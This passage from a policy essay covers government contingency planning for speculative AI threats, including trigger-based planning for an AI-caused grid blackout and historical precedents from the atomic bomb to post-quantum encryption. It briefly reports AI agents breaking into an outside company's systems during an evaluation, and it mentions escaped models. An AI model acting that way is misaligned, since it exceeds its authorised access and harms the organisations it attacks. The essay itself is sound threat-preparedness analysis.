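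The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. More usefully, it directs the department to define tiers of AGI by the capabilities that matter most to national security. An official can then ask whether AI has reached a particular tier in hacking without first deciding whether AGI exists.

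The main objection is that all this would go to an office with a different job. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that the question now was how to scale AI to over three million users (Stanley, 2026). The amendment would add AGI preparedness, advice on export controls, and AI lessons for every general and admiral, but it does not specify an amount of funding for any of these tasks. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its mission stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

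The House added the amendment to its version of the bill by voice vote, in a group of more than 50 amendments, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The group also covered the pay of bomb disposal technicians and a warship named after Phoenix, and members had at most 40 minutes to debate all of it. Their one-line summary of the amendment mentioned Chinese AI and "adversarial AI" but not AGI. So the vote doesn't show that the House had thought about AGI and decided to prepare for it.

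The full House had passed its bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final version, agreed with the Senate, on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Harrigan's amendment belonged in Title II, on research and development, but the contents of Title II include no provision with its heading or a similar one (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

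That suggests that the negotiators dropped the initiative, but doesn't prove it, because they could have moved some or all of it to another title. The previous year's act put most of its AI provisions, including Section 1535, in Title XV, which covers cyberspace (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

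### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead it, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the force exists to carry out the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments between the government and six AI companies. Clayton may also let the industry set up an organisation to regulate itself on safety and security.

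The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can make requests of companies but has no legal power of its own to enforce them, and a later president could quickly dissolve it. Its most visible work so far concerns the companies' own conduct. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

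This puts the head of American intelligence in regular contact with the companies most likely to see a dangerous capability first, though it isn't contingency planning. The Force could also arrange how a company would report an escaped model, and how victims of an attack could get emergency help from the best American models. That would fill two gaps that the July attack exposed, at almost no cost.

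### Triggers

Watching for warning signs is worth little if nobody has agreed what to do when one appears. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method agencies can borrow for this. RAND developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the Army could no longer be sure whom it was preparing to fight.

Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan. They keep those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they were false, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. For each one, they choose signposts, which are events that would show the assumption beginning to fail. They then look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. A signpost becomes a trigger once the agency has agreed what it will do if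 the event occurs.

The plan to put nine analysts on the blackout depends on its estimated probability of 0.5%, which is the product of four estimates (0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, in the order of the table below). Each of the four contains an assumption that could be wrong.

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | New probability | Agreed action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI may not be able to shut down a grid this year | A model shuts down a copy of a grid's control system in two of ten tests | 1% | Buy the transformers and raise the team to 16 |
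| Hostile governments probably won't get such a system | A model that passed the test is stolen by one or published for anyone to use | 5% | Warn the utilities, buy the transformers and raise the team to 32 |
| A hostile government might well not use it | A rival that may have the system mobilises for war | 1% | Send crews to run substations by hand |
| Defences fail one time in ten | After upgrades, testers get through only one time in fifty | 0.1% | Disband the team, but keep two watchers and a recovery planner |

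The new probabilities come from changing one or two of the four estimates. For example, if a model passes the test, the first estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 and the overall probability doubles to 1%. That is above the 0.6% at which the transformers are worth buying, so the agency doesn't need to argue again about whether to buy them. Helping AI companies protect their models from theft would be a shaping action for the second assumption.

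The last row matters as much as the others, because a set of triggers that can only increase the effort isn't a fair test of the threat.

If a hostile government obtained the system and was also mobilising for war, the probability would reach 10%, the point at which the $50 billion programme breaks even. By then it would almost certainly be too late to build the programme. Large programmes against fast threats often have this problem, which is a reason to look for hedges that are quicker to install.

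A trigger therefore has to precede the danger by at least the time the response takes. METR's time horizons, which now grow tenfold in a year, can be used to estimate roughly where to set it. Suppose shutting down a grid would take a skilled person 400 hours. If a defence takes a year to install, the trigger should be a time horizon of 40 hours, somewhat above the 27 hours METR reported for public models in November. If it takes two years, the trigger should be 4 hours, which models have already passed.

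This is only a rough guide, and the trend could slow. But it shows that an agency can't always wait for a warning sign. If the trigger for a defence that takes a long time to put in place has already passed, the agency has to decide now whether to buy it, using whatever estimate of the threat's probability it has.

### How the work goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to create a body and never staff it. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee the responsible use of AI across the armed forces. The Government Accountability Office found that by February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office deals with AI that the military already uses, a much less speculative subject than AGI. If the Pentagon could not fill ten posts for that in nearly four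 years, a steering committee with no posts of its own has little reason to expect better.

Anyone can check for this failure by counting the people who work on the subject full time and asking what the body has decided. Harrigan's amendment would have made that easier by requiring a yearly report to Congress on how many posts exist, how many are filled and how long people stay. It would also have required measurable goals for each duty and an explanation whenever the office missed a goal.

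Triggers fail less visibly. A model passes the agreed test, and someone then argues that the test was too easy or that the real danger begins at the next level. Sometimes the objection is right, as it was for the Metaculus question that relied on graduate exams. But if the agency moves every trigger just as AI reaches it, the triggers have no effect.

If a threshold always changes shortly after a model has passed it, and always in the same direction, the agency may be moving it to avoid acting. An agency can make this harder by recording each threshold with a date and a reason, and by requiring someone outside the team to approve any change. It can also carry out the agreed action first and revise the threshold afterwards. If the action is cheap, such as adding a few analysts for six months, a false alarm does little damage.

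Six months after an exercise, someone should be able to point to a plan, a contract or a list of telephone numbers that changed because of it. Participants usually say they found the day valuable, and they may be right, but that shows only that they enjoyed it or learned something. The Army's exercise in April was its second on AI and looked for policy gaps, so the organisers of a third could begin by asking who has closed the gaps it found. If the same gaps appear again, the Army should spend the money on closing them instead of on another exercise.

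The opposite failure is a small cell that keeps growing. Its members stay because they believe in the threat, and each paper they write is a reason to hire someone to follow up on its findings. Even if everyone is honest, the cell can double in size without any new evidence. To catch this, the agency can record the cell's size next to its written estimate of the threat. If the blackout team has grown from nine people to 16 and its estimate is still 0.5%, seven of them should probably go back to working on ransomware.

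An end date also helps. The steering committee's authority expires at the end of 2027, so its supporters will have to argue for renewing it, and others will have a published report to judge. But Congress might let a useful committee lapse because nothing has happened.

Quiet years are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance that the true yearly probability of the blackout was 4.1% and a 90% chance that it was 0.1%. Five years without a blackout should lower the average estimate only from 0.5% to about 0.43%, because five quiet years were very likely in either case. The agency would learn far more from a single good test of whether a model can break into a copy of a grid.

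## What past speculative threats show

Governments have been deciding what to do about weapons that might never exist since at least 1939, and historians can now see how some of those decisions turned out. The outcome alone is a poor guide to whether a decision was good, because a sensible precaution like fire insurance can prove unnecessary and a reckless choice like driving drunk can end without harm. A fair judgement depends on what officials knew at the time, what they spent, and how they responded to better evidence.

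### The atomic bomb

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, which might split other atoms. A bomb was conceivable but looked impractical. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and nobody had separated more than a trace of it. Physicists estimated that an explosion would need many tons of ordinary uranium.

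Henry Tizard, who chaired the British government's committee on the science of air defence, put the odds against a successful atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. That probability is about one-thirtieth of the lowest estimate for the invented blackout. He still thought the subject worth a little effort, so officials approached the Belgian company that controlled the Congo's uranium, and two university physicists began experiments. By February 1940 one of them, George Thomson, had failed to start a chain reaction in natural uranium and thought the work wasn't worth continuing.

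A month later two refugees from Nazi Germany and Austria, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, asked instead how much *pure* uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their answer was about 600 grams, and they calculated that a five-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum, only a few pages long, also suggested a way to separate the uranium-235. It warned that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians and argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one.

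The figure of 600 grams was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to explode, some eighty times as much. But the error hardly mattered, because the important discovery was that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons, an amount a bomber could carry.

Tizard's committee responded by forming a small group of physicists, later called the MAUD Committee, and put Thomson in charge, although he had just given up on uranium. The universities paid for the work at first, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production later gave them contracts that mostly began at a few thousand pounds each. The physicists measured how uranium-235 behaved and worked out how to separate it by forcing a gas through fine membranes. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was feasible with about 11 kilograms of material and might be ready by the end of 1943. They estimated that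 a separation plant would cost about £5 million.

The United States also started small. After Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt, a government committee recommended $6,000 for graphite and uranium for Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard's experiments at Columbia University. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, eventually cost about $2 billion. But the American committee was slow. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked the British findings in his safe without showing them to his colleagues, and nobody noticed until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain in August 1941 to ask why he had heard nothing. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October.

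The small inquiry was a sound decision even at Tizard's odds, because it cost almost nothing, could change what the government did next, and gave an answer before anyone had to commit large sums. It also worked because the researchers could be proved wrong. If the separation plant had turned out to need a hundred times more electricity than Britain generated, the committee would have reported that and stopped.

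The best-known success of early planning had a good way to start work but no way to stop it when the threat proved unfounded. Frisch, Peierls and Szilard were worried about a German bomb, and Germany never came close to having one. Its army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb wouldn't arrive in time to affect the war, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. By then the Allied project had acquired other purposes, including the war against Japan, and it carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost nobody followed him.

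### Psychic spies

In the early 1970s the CIA heard that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on psychic research. In 1972 the agency began paying physicists at the Stanford Research Institute in California to test "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe a distant place by thought alone. No accepted evidence suggested that anyone could do this, but the case for a short test was much like Tizard's. If remote viewing worked, no secret would be safe, and a test needed only some volunteers and a few sealed envelopes.

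The US programme to test psychic abilities lasted 23 years. The CIA lost interest after a few years, but the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency continued it under a series of code names, the last of which was Stargate. It cost about $20 million, or less than $1 million a year. In 1988 the National Research Council reviewed the field for the Army and found that 130 years of research had produced no scientific justification for believing in psychic abilities, but the programme continued for another seven years.

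The remote-viewing programme ended after Congress told the CIA to take it back and evaluate it. The CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, which asked two outsiders, the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman, to review the laboratory work. They agreed that some experiments had given results too good to be due to chance, but disagreed about why. Utts thought the experiments established a psychic ability. Hyman thought they probably had undiscovered flaws, and noted that independent laboratories hadn't reproduced the results.

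The evaluators settled the matter instead by asking the intelligence officers who had received the reports whether they were useful. The officers said the reports were vague and contained a lot of wrong detail, and the evaluators found no case in which one had guided an operation. The CIA closed the programme in 1995.

An agency needed to know only whether remote viewing helped its work, and anyone could have asked the officers that in 1980. The programme's supporters instead kept asking whether remote viewing was real, which statisticians can argue about indefinitely. Vague reports made it easier to put off the question of usefulness. A viewer who describes a tall structure near water will be right about many places, and people remember the striking matches. Secrecy kept most critics away from the data, and each new sponsor could treat the work as a fresh start. A few sympathetic members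 of Congress also protected the funding, which at less than $1 million a year was too small for senior officials to bother fighting over.

### The hafnium bomb

In 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made a rare form of hafnium release some of its energy early. In this form, called a nuclear *isomer*, the nucleus is stuck in a high-energy state. It normally releases the energy slowly, with a half-life of 31 years. One gram holds about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. If somebody could release that energy on demand, a bomb the size of a grenade could destroy a building.

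Other physicists doubted the result at once, because the effect was far larger than nuclear theory allowed. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, found it implausible. Researchers from three national laboratories then repeated the experiment at Argonne National Laboratory with a much more intense X-ray beam. They did not see the effect in 2001 or in 2003.

Those failures ought to have moved anybody's estimate a long way. Suppose an official had started with a 1% chance that the effect was real, and suppose that an experiment like Argonne's would detect a real effect 95% of the time. After one failure the chance falls to about one in 2,000, and after a second independent failure to about one in 40,000. (The two tests came from much the same team, so the second deserves less weight than that.)

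But Collins and his supporters replied that the laboratories had used the wrong X-ray energies, and they reported new positive results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, kept funding the research and had a panel study how to manufacture the isomer. Congress cut off the money in the mid-2000s, after the Pentagon had spent several million dollars. The journalist Sharon Weinberger told the story in her 2006 book *Imaginary Weapons*.

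It was reasonable to pay an independent laboratory to check the claim, but not to study how to mass-produce the material before any independent laboratory had confirmed the effect. The work continued because officials treated each failed test as a reason to run another, and because the promised weapon was so powerful that even a small chance of success seemed worth funding. They also worried that a rival might develop it first.

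An agency can prevent much of this by making the people who believe in a threat agree, before an experiment, on what result would change their minds. The supporters' objection about X-ray energies might have been correct, but it would have been much more convincing if they had made it before the Argonne team switched on the beam.

### Asteroids

Planetary defence, which involves finding asteroids that might hit the Earth and developing ways to deflect them, is a permanent programme against a very unlikely disaster. In 1998 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. An asteroid that size hits about once in 500,000 years. If it killed a tenth of all Americans, and each life is valued at the $10 million that Jones used, the expected loss would be about $680 million a year. NASA spent about $4 million a year on the search for most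 of the 2000s, so the search would have been worth its cost if it let the country avert at least 1% of that loss.

NASA reached the target a little late, around 2010. None of the large asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the programme has mostly shown that the danger was smaller than people feared. A later target was to find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half of them by 2025.

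The budget grew to about $150 million by 2019, largely to pay for a space telescope and the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In September 2022 NASA crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbited a larger one every 11 hours and 55 minutes. The crash shortened the orbit by about 32 minutes, well above the 73-second change NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost around $325 million and tested only one method on one asteroid, but before it nobody knew whether the method worked.

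The asteroid 2024 YR4, which Narayanan and Kapoor used as their example of a speculative risk, tested the other half of the programme. Astronomers found it in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to wreck a city. An international warning network had already agreed to notify governments whenever an asteroid wider than ten metres had more than a 1% chance of impact. 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in late January 2025, and the network sent its notice. The chance reached 3.1% on 18 February and was close to zero a week later.

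The estimated chance of impact rose and then fell, but each figure was reasonable when astronomers published it. They didn't know exactly where the asteroid would be in December 2032, so they worked out a long line of possible positions. The chance of impact was roughly the share of that line that the Earth covered. As better measurements shortened the line, the Earth at first covered a larger share of it, so the probability rose. Once the line was too short to reach the Earth, the probability fell.

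If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, an estimate of 1% will rise to 3% at most a third of the time, and an estimate that reaches 3% will eventually fall to zero 97 times in 100. Officials shouldn't treat a jump from 1% to 3% as the start of a trend, because if they could predict that next month's figure would be higher, the forecaster should already have raised this month's.

An agency can check its AI estimates by looking at how past forecasts were revised. Forecasters, including superforecasters, have repeatedly had to revise their forecasts towards faster AI progress. Repeated upward revisions suggest that the original estimates were too low.

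The response to 2024 YR4 took some telescope time and a few meetings. Nobody evacuated a city or launched a rocket. With a threshold of 1%, most of the system's alarms will be false, so it needs to be able to tolerate them, as it did here.

### Encryption

The past threat most like AI is that quantum computers could break encryption. In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could quickly break numbers into their prime factors. Much of the internet's security relies on this being extremely hard. No quantum computer large enough to do this existed then, and none exists now. Even so, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition in 2016 for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and digital signatures that run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. NIST published the first three standards in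 August 2024. The White House estimated that year that moving civilian federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a clear reason for starting early. Let x be the number of years that a secret must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will get out. For example, suppose a spy's identity must stay hidden for 30 years and the replacement takes ten. A codebreaking machine that arrives in 35 years could then expose some spies even if the work starts today, because an enemy can record messages sent before the replacement is finished and read them when the machine arrives.

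A rough break-even calculation also supports the spending. If broken encryption would do $1 trillion of harm (an invented figure) and the new standards would avert half of it, $7.1 billion is worth spending if the chance of a quantum codebreaker is above about 1.4%. Many physicists thought the chance of one within a few decades was higher than that.

Another advantage of the open competition over Stargate was that anybody could attack the candidates. In 2022, researchers using ordinary computers broke two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, before any government had adopted either as a standard.

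The planners hadn't been watching for threats from AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In the notice, which appears in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA cited the old worry about quantum computers. It also said that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect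 the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other agencies that day, the NSA added that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The warning confused people, partly because Anthropic had published a different result two days earlier, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the lattice attack would need a large quantum computer. Against the actual standards, it would take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which nobody is close to being able to run. The concerns are more theoretical. Making these schemes bigger would add less security against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed, and somebody will probably improve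 the attack. The group advised organisations to carry on switching to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and build systems in which they can quickly replace one scheme with another.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that a separate discovery was new and valid. According to Martin (2026), in the Record article *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse said the discovery concerned algorithms in use now, but he saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

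Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people thought. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so these weaknesses have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results.

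Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Whitehouse wouldn't say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and the public doesn't know how much computing power it would take. A "weakness" in cryptography can be anything from a practical break to a shortcut that slightly speeds up an attack but leaves it infeasible. The advice to switch suggests that the affected algorithms are among those that the new standards replace, since otherwise switching wouldn't help. In published guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, but as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, it doesn't say there that anyone has broken them, and none of them had approval for the operators' networks anyway.

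Nobody can yet show that the new standards have prevented any harm. But without them, the companies and the NSA would have had to announce a weakness with nothing ready to replace the weak algorithms, and the competition alone took eight years. The decision to start in 2016 therefore looks very good in hindsight. It was also sound given what people knew then, because even a modest chance that quantum computers would work was enough to justify it.

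Agencies can plan for this kind of luck. Governments prepared for one way of breaking encryption that relies on a certain type of mathematics, and their preparation also protects against other ways of breaking it. The recovery planner in the blackout example has the same advantage. The case is weaker evidence for forecasting AI threats in particular, because the people who chose the new standards were thinking about quantum computers.

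Installing the post-quantum algorithms was the slow part. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave agencies until 2030 to protect the encryption keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to protect those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else, according to Matishak and Martin. According to the NSA's notice, some devices have signature checks built into their hardware, which owners may never be able to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but have moved their target to the first half of 2027. Britain is further along in one respect, as Whitehouse said that about 70% of its internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. He also said that some people may see the official deadlines as more optional than officials intended, and that the argument that quantum computers "may never turn up" was no defence.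 That argument was fair about quantum computers but was a poor reason to delay, because they were never the only thing that could break the old algorithms.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a real threat that a government prepared for. The table counts the German bomb separately from the discovery that a bomb was possible, because the inquiry's physics was correct but its assessment of Germany was wrong.

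| Case | Score | Was the decision sound at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The atomic bomb as a capability | Hit | Yes |
| The German atomic bomb | False alarm | Yes, until the evidence of late 1944 |
| Stargate | False alarm | A short test was, but 23 years of work wasn't |
| The hafnium bomb | False alarm | Only until independent tests failed |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | False alarm | Yes |
| Post-quantum encryption | Hit, provisionally | Yes, though installation was too slow |

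The table has no misses, but examples are easy to find. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Nobody had detected it in advance. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one. The forecast was wrong by four years, but US Air Force aircraft sampling the air for radioactive dust had already picked up traces of the test on 3 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. Many people had called this capability speculative.

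The consequences of a false alarm depend mainly on how the government responds to it. Most of the false alarms in the table were cheap. Stargate and the hafnium work together cost much less than DART. The German bomb was the expensive one, because fear of it helped launch the $2 billion Manhattan Project. The false alarm over Iraq's weapons, which isn't in the table, led to a war.

### Why the record is misleading

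About a third of the threats in the table turned out to be real, but that share can't be applied to speculative threats in general, because the table's cases are ones people remember for their drama. The bomb changed history, and psychic spies make a good story. If an analyst spent four months on an implausible weapon in 1983 and found nothing, the case would probably be forgotten.

Selective memory can make an agency's record look much better than it is. Suppose an agency hears about 1,000 speculative threats, of which ten are real. It investigates 200, including eight of the real ones, so it has 192 false alarms and two misses, and it rightly ignores the other 798. If the public later remembers all the real threats but only the four most embarrassing false alarms, the agency's investigations will seem to have found a real threat two-thirds of the time (eight out of 12), when the true figure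 is 4% (eight out of 200).

A 4% hit rate might still be acceptable. If each investigation costs $2 million, all 200 cost $400 million, which is worthwhile as long as the eight hits save more than $50 million each on average.

Memory of successes is also unreliable, because a prevented harm leaves little to remember. If preparation stopped six of the eight real threats so completely that they looked like false alarms, only two of the investigations would seem to have found anything. The "millennium bug" is a real example. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars before the year 2000 on repairing software that stored years as two digits, and then very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others pointed out that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Both groups are probably partly right, but nobody can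 know what would have happened without the repairs.

Secrecy also distorts the record, though not in a consistent direction. Outsiders know what Stargate achieved because Congress ordered a review and the CIA released it. Agencies have reasons to keep other failures classified, but they also hide successes that would reveal a source.

It is therefore easy to pick a precedent that suits the conclusion, such as the atomic bomb to argue for more AI planning or the hafnium bomb to argue for less. A better comparison would include forgotten cases, especially threats that agencies dismissed. An agency could start collecting these now with little effort. Each time it turned down a proposal to study a threat, it would record the date, the estimated probability and the reason. A few years later, someone from another office would check a random sample of the refusals. The share of threats that had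 turned out to be real, say one in 200, would give the agency its own base rate.
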